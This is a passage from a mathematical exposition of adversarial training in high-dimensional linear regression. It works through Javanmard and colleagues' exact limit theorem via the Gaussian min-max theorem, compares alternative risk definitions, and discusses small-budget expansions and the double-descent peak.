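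In the linear model, an adversary who knows x, θ₀ and θ but not y can compute ⟨x, θ₀ − θ⟩, the part of the error that does not come from noise. It then shifts the prediction to make this part larger. If the learner uses θ₀, this part is zero, and the adversary can do no better than choose a direction at random. The table compares the two predictors with σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, adding the noise variance back so that both columns measure error against y.

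| Coefficient vector | AR, adversary does not know y | AR, adversary knows y |
|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| 0.517 θ₀ | 1.50 | 1.76 |

A learner who shrinks θ₀ to resist an adversary who knows the labels will do worse on clean inputs and against an adversary who does not know the labels.

Peng and Yang defend the noiseless target by arguing that when a regression model is used to predict a future value, usually neither the attacker nor the defender knows that value yet. The noiseless target also suits a statistician who wants to estimate the regression function itself. But the adversary still needs a lot of information, because the worst perturbation depends on the true regression function. Peng and Yang suggest that an attacker could estimate this function from data. If the attacker cannot, they treat the risk as the worst possible damage rather than a forecast of what an attack would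 do.

They also relate their definition to TRADES, a training method that penalises the clean error plus the largest change in the prediction that a perturbation can cause. TRADES chooses the perturbation without using the label. They subtract the noise variance from the TRADES objective and prove that the noiseless-target risk is between 1/5 and 2 times the result. Other recent theoretical work uses the same target, such as *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), which studies wide neural networks.

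One argument for measuring error against the noisy label is that forecasts are judged by what happens, which includes the noise. Much of the experimental work on attacks, which Peng and Yang cite for this definition, lets the adversary see the correct output first. This is natural for images, where an attacker can look at the picture and know the correct answer. It is less natural for a noisy quantity that nobody has measured yet, but even there the definition gives a guarantee against attackers with inside information. The definition also matches adversarial training, which uses the labels to choose the worst perturbations.

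Peng and Yang consider both definitions reasonable in different settings, and they prove that the risk against an adversary who sees the label is at most a constant times the sum of the noiseless-target risk and the noise variance. This bound is enough for their purpose of finding how fast the risk can fall as the sample grows. It cannot determine which shrinkage factor is best, because the difference in risk between θ₀ and 0.517 θ₀ can fall within the constant factor.

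For multiples of θ₀, the exact difference is easy to write down. Apart from the constant σ², knowing the label adds

2cε_test sV(√(σ² + (1 − s)²V²) − (1 − s)V)

to the adversarial risk. Reducing s makes both factors smaller: the predictor gets shorter, and noise accounts for less of its total error. The best predictor against an adversary who sees the label is therefore never longer than the best predictor against one who does not.

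Because the target is noiseless, σ does not appear in the population calculation, but noise in the training labels can still increase the risk. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study methods that fit every training label exactly or nearly so. These methods reproduce the noise at the training points, and an adversary can move a new input to a nearby training point where the noise was large. Their lower bound on the risk contains an extra term for this effect.

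### Perturbations that change the true value

The target, whether y or ⟨x, θ₀⟩, keeps its original value when the adversary moves the input. But moving x along θ₀ changes ⟨x, θ₀⟩, so one could argue that the prediction should change too. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) avoids this objection by allowing only perturbations that leave the true value unchanged. In the Gaussian model, these perturbations are perpendicular to θ₀, so they can affect a prediction only through the part of θ perpendicular to θ₀.

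A multiple of θ₀ has no component perpendicular to θ₀, so these attacks do not affect it. The true coefficients then minimise both risks at every budget and noise level, so the frontier is a single point. With unlimited data, the whole tradeoff therefore comes from perturbations that change the true value while the target stays fixed.

Whether that makes sense depends on what the perturbation represents. If someone falsifies a sensor reading, the quantity of interest stays the same, so a predictor that follows the false reading makes an error. If the inputs really have changed, following them is correct. With limited data, a problem generally arises in both cases, because the estimated θ has a perpendicular part that even the restricted adversary can exploit.

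### Worst-case and random perturbations

The tradeoff also depends on the adversary being able to find the direction of θ. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) requires the predictor to withstand all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations in the ball of radius ε_test, and derives how fast the tradeoff then fades as the dimension grows. The loss on each input becomes the smallest value that the loss under perturbation exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. Setting ρ = 0 restores the worst case.

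In high dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball of radius ε_test lies close to its surface, and the component of a random point along any fixed direction is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation ε_test/√p. A random perturbation therefore typically shifts the prediction by about ε_test‖θ‖/√p, while the worst perturbation shifts it by ε_test‖θ‖.

The paper proves that, for any fixed ρ > 0, the best achievable risk differs from the standard risk of θ₀ by at most order 1/√p. It is enough to consider θ₀ itself, because its risk under random perturbations is already within that distance of its standard risk, so a learner in high dimensions can keep θ₀.

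With p = 1000, σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the worst perturbations raise the risk of θ₀ from 1 to 2.05. If the requirement excludes the worst 1% of perturbations, the risk rises only to about 1.06, and if it excludes only the worst one in a million, to about 1.125. Both of these increases shrink by a factor of about 10 when the dimension grows by a factor of 100. Random perturbations would need a length of about 15.8, half the length of a typical input, to shift predictions as much as the worst perturbation of length 0.5.

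*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which includes the same result, argues that worst-case training is too conservative because it lets rare events determine the predictor. This is a good argument when the perturbations come from faulty sensors or other causes unrelated to θ, but not when an adversary knows θ and can choose one of the rare harmful perturbations every time.

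## The limit theorem: the exact risks of adversarial training at a fixed ratio of samples to dimension

With limited data, the estimate also has errors in direction. Theorem 3.3 of Javanmard and colleagues gives the exact outcome of adversarial training in the proportional limit. It replaces a minimisation over p coefficients, which depends on np random inputs, with a deterministic problem with five unknowns.

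### Why two numbers are enough

The risks depend on the estimate θ̂ only through its distance from θ₀ and its length, so the theorem only needs to give the limits of ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p and ‖θ̂‖/√p. The individual coefficients of θ̂ remain random in the limit.

The proof is easier to follow with every label divided by √p, so that θ₀ has length V and the noise has standard deviation σ. The points 0, θ₀ and θ̂ then form a triangle whose sides are V, the distance α from θ̂ to θ₀, and the length m of θ̂. Since three sides determine a triangle, α and m also give the angle between θ̂ and θ₀.

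The theorem holds for every δ > 0 if the training budget ε is positive. At ε = 0 it requires δ > 1, because ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions when there are fewer samples than coefficients (δ < 1), and its error has no finite limit at δ = 1.

### Training as a min-max problem

Up to a constant factor, adversarial training minimises

(1/2p) Σ (|yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)².

Here the data matrix X, whose rows are the training inputs, sits inside absolute values and squares. Javanmard and colleagues move it to a simpler place. They write z = θ − θ₀ for the estimation error and introduce a separate vector v for the n training residuals, with the constraint v = w − Xz, where w is the vector of label noise. They then enforce the constraint with a vector u of n multipliers:

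min over z and v, max over u, of (1/√p) uᵀ(Xz − w + v) + (1/2p) Σ (|vᵢ| + ε‖θ₀ + z‖)².

If v violates the constraint, the maximum over u is infinite, so the minimising v must satisfy it. The purpose of this maximisation is to make X appear only in the product uᵀXz, which is linear in X. It is separate from the adversary's maximisation, whose solution is already included in the second term.

### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

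A general theorem about Gaussian matrices applies to problems of this form. Let X have independent standard Gaussian entries, and let ψ be a function that does not involve X. The primary problem is

Φ = min over z, max over u, of uᵀXz + ψ(z, u),

and the auxiliary problem is

φ = min over z, max over u, of ‖z‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀz + ψ(z, u),

where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and p entries. For n = 2000 and p = 1000, the matrix X contains two million random numbers, while g and h together contain 3000.

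Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, proved two comparisons between the optimal values:

- If z and u range over closed, bounded sets and ψ is continuous, then P(Φ < c) ≤ 2P(φ ≤ c) for every number c.
- If the two sets are also convex, and ψ is convex in z and concave in u, then P(|Φ − c| > t) ≤ 2P(|φ − c| ≥ t) for every c and every t > 0.

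The second comparison implies that if φ concentrates around some number as the dimensions grow, then Φ concentrates around the same number. One can therefore study the easier problem instead.

The first comparison goes back to work by Yehoram Gordon in the 1980s, and it rests on how strongly different choices of z and u are correlated. For fixed z and u, the product uᵀXz is Gaussian with variance ‖u‖²‖z‖², whereas its replacement has twice that variance. Gordon made the variances equal by adding to the primary problem an extra term, a single independent Gaussian number times ‖z‖‖u‖. For two pairs (z, u) and (z′, u′), the covariance in this modified primary problem then exceeds the covariance in the auxiliary problem by

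(‖z‖‖z′‖ − zᵀz′)(‖u‖‖u′‖ − uᵀu′),

as Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*, set out. This difference is never negative, and it is zero when z = z′. For a single z, the maximum over u therefore has the same distribution in both problems, apart from the common term ψ. Across different values of z, the modified primary problem is more strongly correlated, so its values spread out less and their minimum is less likely to be very low. Removing the extra term costs the factor of 2, because the extra number is negative half the time, and in those cases its removal can only raise the optimal value.

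Convexity lets us swap the minimum and maximum in the primary problem. Applying the first comparison to the swapped problem, with its sign reversed, then gives an upper bound on Φ.

The smallest singular value of X, the least factor by which X can stretch a vector, is an example without convexity. Here z and u range over unit spheres and ψ is zero, so the auxiliary problem has the value ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, which is close to √n − √p. For n = 2000 and p = 1000 this is about 13.1. By the first comparison, the smallest singular value is unlikely to be much below that. The second comparison does not apply because a sphere is not convex, so the method gives no upper bound.

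### Checking the conditions

Adversarial training meets the convexity conditions. The quantity |vᵢ| + ε‖θ‖ is nonnegative and jointly convex in v and θ, so its square is also convex. Minimising over v preserves convexity in z and makes ψ concave in u, since a minimum of functions that are linear in u is concave.

Bounded sets are harder to obtain, because neither z nor u has a natural limit. Javanmard and colleagues restrict z to length at most K_α, a number slightly larger than the limiting error they want to find. The restriction is valid because the training loss is convex, so a minimiser strictly inside the ball ‖z‖ ≤ K_α also minimises the loss over all z. To bound u, they use the optimality conditions, which express each multiplier in terms of the worst-case error on the corresponding training sample. Those errors are bounded with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−cn) for some constant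 c > 0, so u is shorter than some fixed length K_β.

The comparisons concern the optimal value, but the risks depend on where the optimum lies. To locate it, one solves the auxiliary problem twice, once over all z and once over only those z whose length lies outside a narrow band around α*, the length of the auxiliary solution. If the second optimal value is higher by a fixed margin, then the same holds in the primary problem, and the length of θ̂ − θ₀ must lie inside the band. The set outside the band is not convex, but the argument needs only a lower bound on the optimal value over that set, which the first comparison provides without convexity. Akhtiamov and colleagues show that if each of the two auxiliary values behaves as expected with probability at least 1 − η, the length of θ̂ − θ₀ lies in the band with probability at least 1 − 4η.

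### From vectors to five scalars

The auxiliary problem still contains vectors with thousands of entries. Javanmard and colleagues eliminate these vectors one at a time, and each of the five scalars is a length that remains.

They start with u. For a given length β, its best direction is easy to find, and the terms that contained u become

β‖αg − w + v‖/√p + βhᵀz/√p, with α = ‖z‖.

The entries of w − αg are Gaussian with variance α² + σ², like the clean errors of θ̂ on fresh inputs, so the first term measures how far the training residuals v are from a typical set of fresh errors. The second term falls when z points against the random direction h. It represents overfitting, in which the learner lowers the training loss by adding to θ a component unrelated to θ₀.

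The next variable is z. In *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016) showed that any problem of minimising a loss on the residuals plus a separate penalty on the coefficients reduces to four scalars. Adversarial training does not have this form, because its middle term multiplies the size of the residuals by the length of θ. Javanmard and colleagues therefore rewrite the loss, as a function of z, as the upper envelope of linear functions with slopes q. They then optimise over the direction of q, which leaves its length γ as the fifth scalar.

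The remaining two scalars come from the identity

‖a‖ = min over τ > 0 of ‖a‖²/(2τ) + τ/2,

whose minimum lies at τ = ‖a‖. It turns lengths into squared lengths, which are sums over coordinates, and then each training sample can be treated separately. One use of the identity introduces τ_g, the distance between v and w − αg divided by √p. The other introduces τ_h, the length of βh/√p + q.

With the length of θ held at its optimal value, the residual of each training sample solves a problem in one variable. If eᵢ is the fresh error, the i-th entry of w − αg, then vᵢ minimises

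(β/2τ_g)(vᵢ − eᵢ)² + ½(|vᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)².

The solution is vᵢ = 0 whenever |eᵢ| is at most (τ_g/β)ε‖θ‖. Larger errors keep their sign, lose that amount and are then divided by 1 + τ_g/β. Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding, and it is also how the Lasso sets coefficients to zero. Here it sets some training residuals to zero, because the worst-case loss has a kink where the residual vanishes. The theorem's sixth quantity, τ*, is the threshold measured in standard deviations of the fresh error:

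τ* = (τ_g/β)ε‖θ‖/√(α² + σ²).

Once every vector has gone, the law of large numbers replaces the remaining random averages by constants. For example, ‖h‖²/p tends to 1.

In this reduction, Javanmard and colleagues swap the minimum and maximum of the auxiliary problem. That problem is not obviously convex in z and concave in u, since ‖z‖gᵀu is concave in z when gᵀu is negative. They rely on an earlier argument that the swap is valid in the limit because the primary problem does have that structure. They also need the solution to converge, which does not follow from convergence of the objective at each fixed set of scalars alone. For this they use the standard fact that convex functions that converge at every point converge uniformly on closed, bounded sets.

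### The scalar problem

With the abbreviations

ω = √(α² + σ²) and a = γ(τ_g + β)/(δεβω),

the objective of Theorem 3.3 is

D(α, β, γ, τ_h, τ_g) = δβω²/(2(τ_g + β)) + J − α(γ² + β²)/(2τ_h) + γ√(α²β²/τ_h² + V²) − ατ_h/2 + βτ_g/2.

The term J is zero if a ≤ √(2/π). Otherwise

J = δβ²ω²/(2τ_g(τ_g + β)) · (erf(τ*/√2) − aτ*),

where erf(τ/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −τ and τ, and τ* is the solution of

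a − (β/τ_g)τ − τ·erf(τ/√2) − √(2/π)e^(−τ²/2) = 0.

The left side falls steadily as τ grows from zero, so there is exactly one positive solution when a > √(2/π) and none otherwise.

The problem is to maximise D over β between 0 and K_β and over γ, τ_h ≥ 0, and to minimise it over α between 0 and K_α and τ_g ≥ 0. The function is convex in the two variables of the minimisation and concave in the three variables of the maximisation. Stars mark the values at the solution. In the original units, the theorem then states that, in probability,

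‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p → α*²,

‖θ̂‖/√p → β*τ*√(α*² + σ²)/(ετ_g*).

The second limit comes from solving the definition of τ* for the length of θ. When a ≤ √(2/π), the proof gives a limiting length of zero.

Corollary 3.4 puts these limits into the formulas for the two risks. If B = β*τ*/(ετ_g*), which is the length of θ̂ divided by its typical clean error, then

SR → σ² + α*²,

AR → (σ² + α*²)(1 + ε_test²B² + 2√(2/π) ε_test B).

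B is the reciprocal of the quantity A in the fixed-point equations for the frontier. For a given test budget, B determines the factor by which an attack multiplies the standard risk.

### Computing one point of an algorithmic curve

To find one point, we fix δ, σ, V and the training budget ε, and start from any positive values of the five scalars. We find τ* for those values by bisection, since the left side of its equation is decreasing. We then adjust α and τ_g to lower D and the other three scalars to raise it, recompute τ*, and repeat until the values stop changing. Javanmard and colleagues recommend gradient steps for the adjustments, but we can also use a numerical solver on the five equations that set the derivatives to zero. The two limits then give SR and AR.

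The table below gives the solution for δ = 2, σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5. The ε = 0 column shows ordinary least squares.

| Scalar | What it measures at the solution | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | distance from θ̂ to θ₀ | 1 | 0.649 |
| β | length of the multiplier vector u | 1 | 1.641 |
| γ | increase in training loss per unit of extra length of θ, with residuals held fixed | 0 | 1.029 |
| τ_g | distance between training residuals and fresh errors, divided by √p | 1 | 0.506 |
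| τ_h | length of βh/√p + q, with no simple statistical meaning | 1 | 1.250 |
| τ* | threshold below which a residual becomes zero | 0 | 0.101 |

The values in the last column give a = 1.129. The three terms subtracted from a in the equation for τ* are 0.327, 0.008 and 0.794, which also add up to 1.129.

The standard risk is 1 + 0.649², or 1.42. The length of θ̂ is 0.780 and B is 0.654, so the adversarial risk at a test budget of 0.5 is 2.31. The point (1.42, 2.31) lies on the algorithmic curve for δ = 2. Least squares gives (2.00, 4.10), so adversarial training lowers both risks here. However, its adversarial risk of 2.31 is still higher than the 2.00 from always predicting zero.

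The scalar problem does not involve the test budget, so the same solution applies to every test budget. At a test budget of 0.25, for instance, the adversarial risk of this predictor is 1.83. Solving the scalar problem again for other training budgets gives the rest of the curve.

The quantity β²/δ is the average worst-case squared loss on the training sample, except that samples with zero residual count for slightly less. In the example it is 1.35, while the adversarial risk, which is the average worst-case loss on fresh inputs at the same budget, is 2.31. The training loss therefore understates the loss under attack on new data.

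Setting the derivatives of D with respect to β and τ_g to zero shows that, at the solution, τ_g also equals the length of the part of θ̂ perpendicular to θ₀. The part along θ₀ therefore has length √(0.780² − 0.506²) = 0.594, and the angle between θ̂ and θ₀ is about 40 degrees. Adversarial training at this budget has shortened the useful part of the vector by about 40%, and the perpendicular part, which points in a wrong direction, is nearly as long as the useful part that remains. The equality can also be used to check a numerical solution. The shortfall along θ₀, computed from the error, is √(0.649² − 0.506²) = 0.406, and 0.594 and 0.406 add up to V = 1.

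With a threshold of 0.101 standard deviations, about 8% of the training residuals in the auxiliary problem are exactly zero. Theorem 3.3 covers only the error and the length of θ̂, so it does not extend this result to the actual training residuals. But the actual loss has the same kink at zero, so θ̂ probably fits some of the samples exactly too.

### Two cases with known answers

At ε = 0 adversarial training is ordinary least squares, whose risk statisticians know from a direct calculation. In this case γ = 0 and the objective becomes

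δβ(α² + σ²)/(2(τ_g + β)) − αβ²/(2τ_h) − ατ_h/2 + βτ_g/2.

The best τ_h is β, which turns the two middle terms into −αβ. The best τ_g satisfies (τ_g + β)² = δ(α² + σ²). Substituting both leaves

β(√(δ(α² + σ²)) − α) − β²/2.

The maximum over β is half the square of the expression in the outer brackets, and that expression is smallest when δα² = α² + σ². Hence

α*² = σ²/(δ − 1) and SR → δσ²/(δ − 1).

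For δ = 2 and σ = 1, the limiting values are α*² = 1 and a standard risk of 2. For finite samples, direct calculation gives an average squared error of σ²p/(n − p − 1) in these units, which is 1.001 when n = 2000 and p = 1000.

The length formula has ε in its denominator, so its value at ε = 0 is the limit as τ* and ε go to zero together. A simple argument gives the same result. The error of least squares is equally likely to point in any direction, so in high dimensions it is almost perpendicular to θ₀. The squared length of θ̂ is therefore V² + α*², which is 2 in the example and gives the adversarial risk of 4.10 at a test budget of 0.5.

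At the other extreme, adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero once ε reaches Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold, ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|. In the proportional limit, the average of |yᵢ| tends to √(2/π)·√(V² + σ²), and the squared length of the average of yᵢxᵢ tends to V² + (V² + σ²)/δ. The threshold therefore tends to

√(π/2) · √(V²/(V² + σ²) + 1/δ).

The scalar problem reproduces this threshold. A solution with zero coefficients has α = V and τ_g = 0, and the remaining conditions are τ_h = δV, γ² = β² + δ²V² and β² ≥ δ(V² + σ²). Some β then satisfies the requirement a ≤ √(2/π) exactly when ε is at least the threshold above. With V = σ = 1, the threshold is 1.25 for δ = 2 and falls towards the earlier value of 0.886 as data become unlimited. With less data, the coefficients reach zero only at a larger ε, because chance correlations between inputs and labels make the training data look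 more predictable than they are.

This case also reveals a small flaw in the theorem's claim that all five scalars are unique. For budgets above the threshold, an interval of values of β solves the problem, each with its own γ. The limits are unaffected, because all these solutions give error V and length zero. The uniqueness proof shows only that α is unique, which is enough for the standard risk.

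### What the theorem covers

The limits hold in probability, meaning that for any fixed tolerance, the chance that the risks of the trained predictor differ from the formulas by more than that tolerance goes to zero as n and p grow. Javanmard and colleagues do not derive how fast this happens. The min-max theorem also holds at finite sizes, and Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi used it to bound how far the optimal value strays from its typical value. In this problem, their bound limits the fluctuations of the optimal training loss to about 1/√p. This constrains the minimiser only loosely, because a loss that curves upwards from its minimum is nearly flat close to it. A fluctuation of size 1/√p in the loss can be consistent with a shift of size p^(−1/4) in the minimiser, or about 0.18 for p = 1000. Javanmard and colleagues found much closer agreement between theory and simulation at p = 1000.

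The result describes the exact minimiser of the training loss. It applies to any method that reaches the minimum, which gradient descent can do with suitable step sizes because the loss is convex. Sabelli instead analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample only once. The resulting risks depend on the learning rate and need not match those in Theorem 3.3.

The theorem requires a Euclidean attack. The scalar objective depends on θ₀ only through its length V because rotating all the inputs changes neither their distribution nor the Euclidean length of a perturbation. If the adversary could instead change every entry of x by up to ε, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients would replace ‖θ‖. That sum changes under rotation, so the risks would depend on how the entries of θ₀ are distributed and would require a different formula.

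The theorem requires Gaussian inputs with independent entries of equal variance. Javanmard and colleagues remark that their method extends to correlated Gaussian inputs, but they omit the longer derivation. Such an extension still assumes that all samples come from the same distribution. The standard min-max theorem does not apply when a training set combines several sources with different covariances, so Akhtiamov and colleagues developed a more general version for this case.

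For non-Gaussian inputs, the evidence comes from related problems. Many results about large random matrices depend only on the mean and variance of the entries, a property called universality. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) conjectures that universality holds for adversarially trained classifiers whenever the inputs have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones. In its simulations, the standard and adversarial errors still matched the Gaussian formulas when random signs replaced the Gaussian noise in the inputs. This makes it plausible that the regression formulas also hold for non-Gaussian inputs, at least when the entries are independent and no single coefficient dominates θ₀. If one coefficient did dominate, ⟨x, θ₀ − θ̂⟩ could be far from Gaussian, and the factor √(2/π) in the adversarial risk would then be wrong.

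## Expansions and simulations: what the ratio of samples to dimension changes

The scalar problem gives an algorithmic curve for every sample-to-dimension ratio δ, but only in the limit of infinite size. Simulations with a thousand coefficients show how well the curves hold at finite size. Expansions for small training budgets explain the shape of the curves, which depends on whether δ is above or below 1.

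### The simulations

Javanmard and colleagues tested the tradeoff curves with p = 1000, σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. For several values of δ and a range of training budgets, they drew a training sample and minimised the adversarial training loss by gradient descent. They put the fitted coefficients into the exact formulas for SR and AR, so the results contain no error from a finite test set. They plot the results against the theory and call the agreement a "rather close match", but they don't quantify the gap.

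A second set of simulations covers only the standard risk, as a function of the training budget. These simulations use a θ₀ with each entry drawn from a standard Gaussian and average the results over 100 draws of the inputs and noise, for several values of δ below 1 and several above. The simulated curves have the same shapes as the theoretical ones.

Averaging matters most near δ = 1. For ordinary least squares, the standard risk varies between training samples with a standard deviation of about

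σ²√(2δ/(p(δ − 1)³)).

With σ = 1 and p = 1000, this is 0.06 at δ = 2, where the mean risk is 2, and 1.5 at δ = 1.1, where the mean risk is 11. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the 0.06 and the 1.5 by a factor of ten.

The simulated data follow the same Gaussian model as the theorem, so the agreement supports using the limit at moderate sizes but is not evidence about other kinds of data.

### The slope at small training budgets

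For δ > 1, Proposition A.1 of Javanmard and colleagues gives the first correction to the least-squares risk for a small training budget ε:

SR = δσ²/(δ − 1) − 2√(2/π) · σ³δ^(3/2) / ((δ − 1)²√(σ² + V²(δ − 1))) · ε + O(ε²).

They derive it from the scalar problem. A shorter derivation starts from least squares and computes how far a small ε moves the solution. As before, we divide all labels by √p.

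Let rᵢ be the training residuals. Without its ε² term, the training loss is

Σ rᵢ² + 2ε‖θ‖ Σ|rᵢ|.

At ε = 0 the minimiser is the least-squares estimate θ_LS, whose error is z = θ_LS − θ₀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀw. Setting the gradient to zero for small ε shows that the minimiser moves by

Δ = −ε(XᵀX)⁻¹[(Σ|rᵢ|/‖θ_LS‖)θ_LS − ‖θ_LS‖Xᵀsign(r)].

The first term in the square brackets shortens the coefficient vector. The second adjusts the fit to reduce the absolute residuals.

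The standard risk changes by 2⟨z, Δ⟩. The second term contributes nothing in the limit, because with Gaussian noise the least-squares residuals are independent of the error z, which is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. For the same reason, only the z in θ_LS = θ₀ + z matters in the first term. What remains is

−2ε(Σ|rᵢ|/‖θ_LS‖) · zᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹z.

Each factor has a known limit:

- Σ|rᵢ|/p tends to √(2/π)σ√(δ(δ − 1)). The residuals are smaller than the noise because least squares absorbs a share 1/δ of the noise variance.
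- ‖θ_LS‖ tends to √(V² + σ²/(δ − 1)).
- p·zᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹z tends to σ²δ/(δ − 1)³.

Multiplying these gives the slope in the proposition. The calculation also confirms that the proposition is correct to include the factor 2, which the last line of the paper's proof omits.

With σ = V = 1, the expansion gives

- SR ≈ 2 − 3.19ε for δ = 2,
- SR ≈ 1.111 − 0.197ε for δ = 10.

The straight line is accurate only for very small budgets. At δ = 2 and ε = 0.12 it gives 1.62, while the scalar problem gives 1.71.

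The slope is much steeper at δ = 2 because of the third limit. When n is not much larger than p, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions. Least squares makes its largest errors in those directions, and the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ makes the shortening strongest there too. The slope diverges as δ falls to 1. It is zero if σ = 0, since least squares then recovers θ₀ exactly.

### Where the tradeoff begins

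The slope is negative for every finite δ above 1 and every positive noise level. A small training budget also shortens the coefficient vector, so the adversarial risk falls together with the standard risk. Javanmard and colleagues' proposition shows that the algorithmic curve starts with a stretch where both risks fall, although they introduce the curve expecting larger training budgets to lower adversarial risk and raise standard risk. The tradeoff begins only at the training budget that minimises standard risk.

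Solving the scalar problem for σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5 gives the following values.

| δ | Training budget ε | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (least squares) | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 (lowest SR) | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.04 (lowest AR) | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0 (least squares) | 1.11 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 0.12 (lowest SR) | 1.10 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.60 (lowest AR) | 1.35 | 1.83 |

At δ = 2, raising the training budget lowers both risks until the budget reaches 0.52. Between 0.52 and 1.04, raising it lowers one risk but increases the other. Above 1.04, raising it increases both.

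The lowest adversarial risk occurs at a training budget above the test budget of 0.5, and the gap between the two budgets is larger when data are scarcer. A larger training budget compensates for estimation error. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly found in experiments that the best training budget was not always the test budget.

The early gain occurs because a small enough ε reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. These two terms add up to the squared error. The variance comes from the part of the estimate perpendicular to θ₀, and the bias comes from the shortfall along θ₀. Least squares has no shortfall. A small ε introduces one proportional to ε, so the squared bias grows in proportion to ε², while the variance falls by an amount proportional to ε.

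At δ = 2, raising ε from 0 to 0.5 cuts the variance from 1.00 to 0.26 and adds a squared bias of 0.16. At δ = 10, the variance is only 0.111 at ε = 0, and raising ε to 0.12 cuts it to 0.089 and adds a squared bias of about 0.010. Ridge regression, which Sabelli linked to adversarial training, makes the same tradeoff between variance and bias.

For large δ the balance has a simple form. The slope in Proposition A.1 approaches −2√(2/π)σ³/(Vδ), and the squared bias approaches its value with unlimited data, (2/π)σ²ε². The sum is smallest at

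ε ≈ √(π/2) · σ/(Vδ),

where the standard risk is about σ⁴/(V²δ²) below that of least squares. At δ = 10 this predicts a best budget of 0.125 and a gain of 0.010, close to the exact 0.117 and 0.012. At δ = 100 the best budget is about 0.0125 and the gain about 0.0001, so adversarial training hardly helps on clean inputs.

Javanmard and colleagues report that at δ = 10 the harm to standard risk (SR) starts at ε = 0.15, meaning that further increases in ε raise SR. In the scalar problem, SR reaches its minimum at a slightly smaller ε, but the curve is so flat there that SR differs by only about 0.001 between the two budgets. SR stays below that of least squares until ε reaches about 0.23.

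This dependence on sample size resembles results for neural networks. Javanmard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training usually reduced accuracy on clean inputs but improved it when training samples were few. In the linear model, this happens because adversarial training regularises the estimate, which helps more when the estimate is noisy.

### More parameters than samples

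When δ < 1, many coefficient vectors fit every training label exactly. As ε tends to zero, adversarial training selects the one with the smallest norm. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies this estimator without an adversary.

Its risk follows from a short calculation. The training inputs span n of the p dimensions, and the minimum-norm fit lies in that span. Without noise, it would be the projection of θ₀ onto the span, which keeps a share δ of the squared length and misses V²(1 − δ). To fit the noise as well, the learner adds a vector of squared length σ²δ/(1 − δ). The standard risk is therefore

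σ² + V²(1 − δ) + σ²δ/(1 − δ) = V²(1 − δ) + σ²/(1 − δ).

For σ = V = 1, this risk is 10.1 at δ = 0.9, 2.5 at δ = 0.5 and 2.05 at δ = 0.2. With this much noise, the risk of the minimum-norm fit stays above 2, which is the risk of always predicting zero.

Adversarial training does much better with a larger budget. At δ = 0.5, the standard risk falls from 2.5 to a minimum of 1.79 near ε = 1.37. Over the same range, the adversarial risk at a test budget of 0.5 falls from 4.42 to about 2.3. Both risks also fall at first when δ > 1, but over a much narrower range of training budgets.

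At ε = 0, however, the curve slopes downward for δ > 1 but is flat for δ < 1. At δ = 0.5, for example, the standard risk is still 2.48 at ε = 0.385, less than 1% below its starting value. Javanmard and colleagues describe the curves for δ < 1 as decreasing for small to moderate budgets and steeper as δ approaches 1. Both descriptions fit the scalar problem, because the flat stretch shrinks to nothing as δ approaches 1.

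### The double-descent peak

With the training budget held fixed, the standard risk varies with the number of parameters per sample, p/n = 1/δ. Without an adversary in training, it rises without limit as p/n approaches 1 and falls beyond that point. In many models, the risk falls as parameters are added, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The first fall is absent in this model because every added parameter belongs to the true relationship and the signal strength per parameter stays fixed.

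Javanmard and colleagues plotted the standard risk against p/n for several training budgets, using both Theorem 3.3 and simulations. The peak remained under adversarial training and moved to larger p/n as ε grew. The table shows the shift for σ = V = 1.

| δ | p/n | SR as ε tends to 0 | SR at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1.88 |
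| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.63 | 2.37 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.90 | 2.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

A training budget of 0.5 replaces the infinite peak at p/n = 1 with a low one near p/n = 1.7. At δ = 1 the penalty on length prevents the very long coefficient vectors that make least squares fail. At δ = 0.3 the penalty makes almost no difference, because the minimum-norm fit is already short. The peak therefore moves to intermediate ratios, where the learner still fits much of the noise and needs a fairly long vector to do so.

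In both columns the risk is lowest at large δ, where there are many samples per parameter. Javanmard and colleagues note that this differs from the usual account of double descent, in which very large models perform best. In this model, adding parameters beyond the peak lowers the risk, but never to the level reached at large δ.

They describe the shift of the peak as a shift of the interpolation threshold, the ratio beyond which a model fits all its training labels exactly. With adversarial training, the peak and this threshold are not quite the same. At δ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, close to the peak, the auxiliary problem behind the theorem sets only about 73% of the training residuals to zero. This share rises gradually with the number of parameters, without a jump at the peak.

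### When training returns exactly the minimum-norm fit

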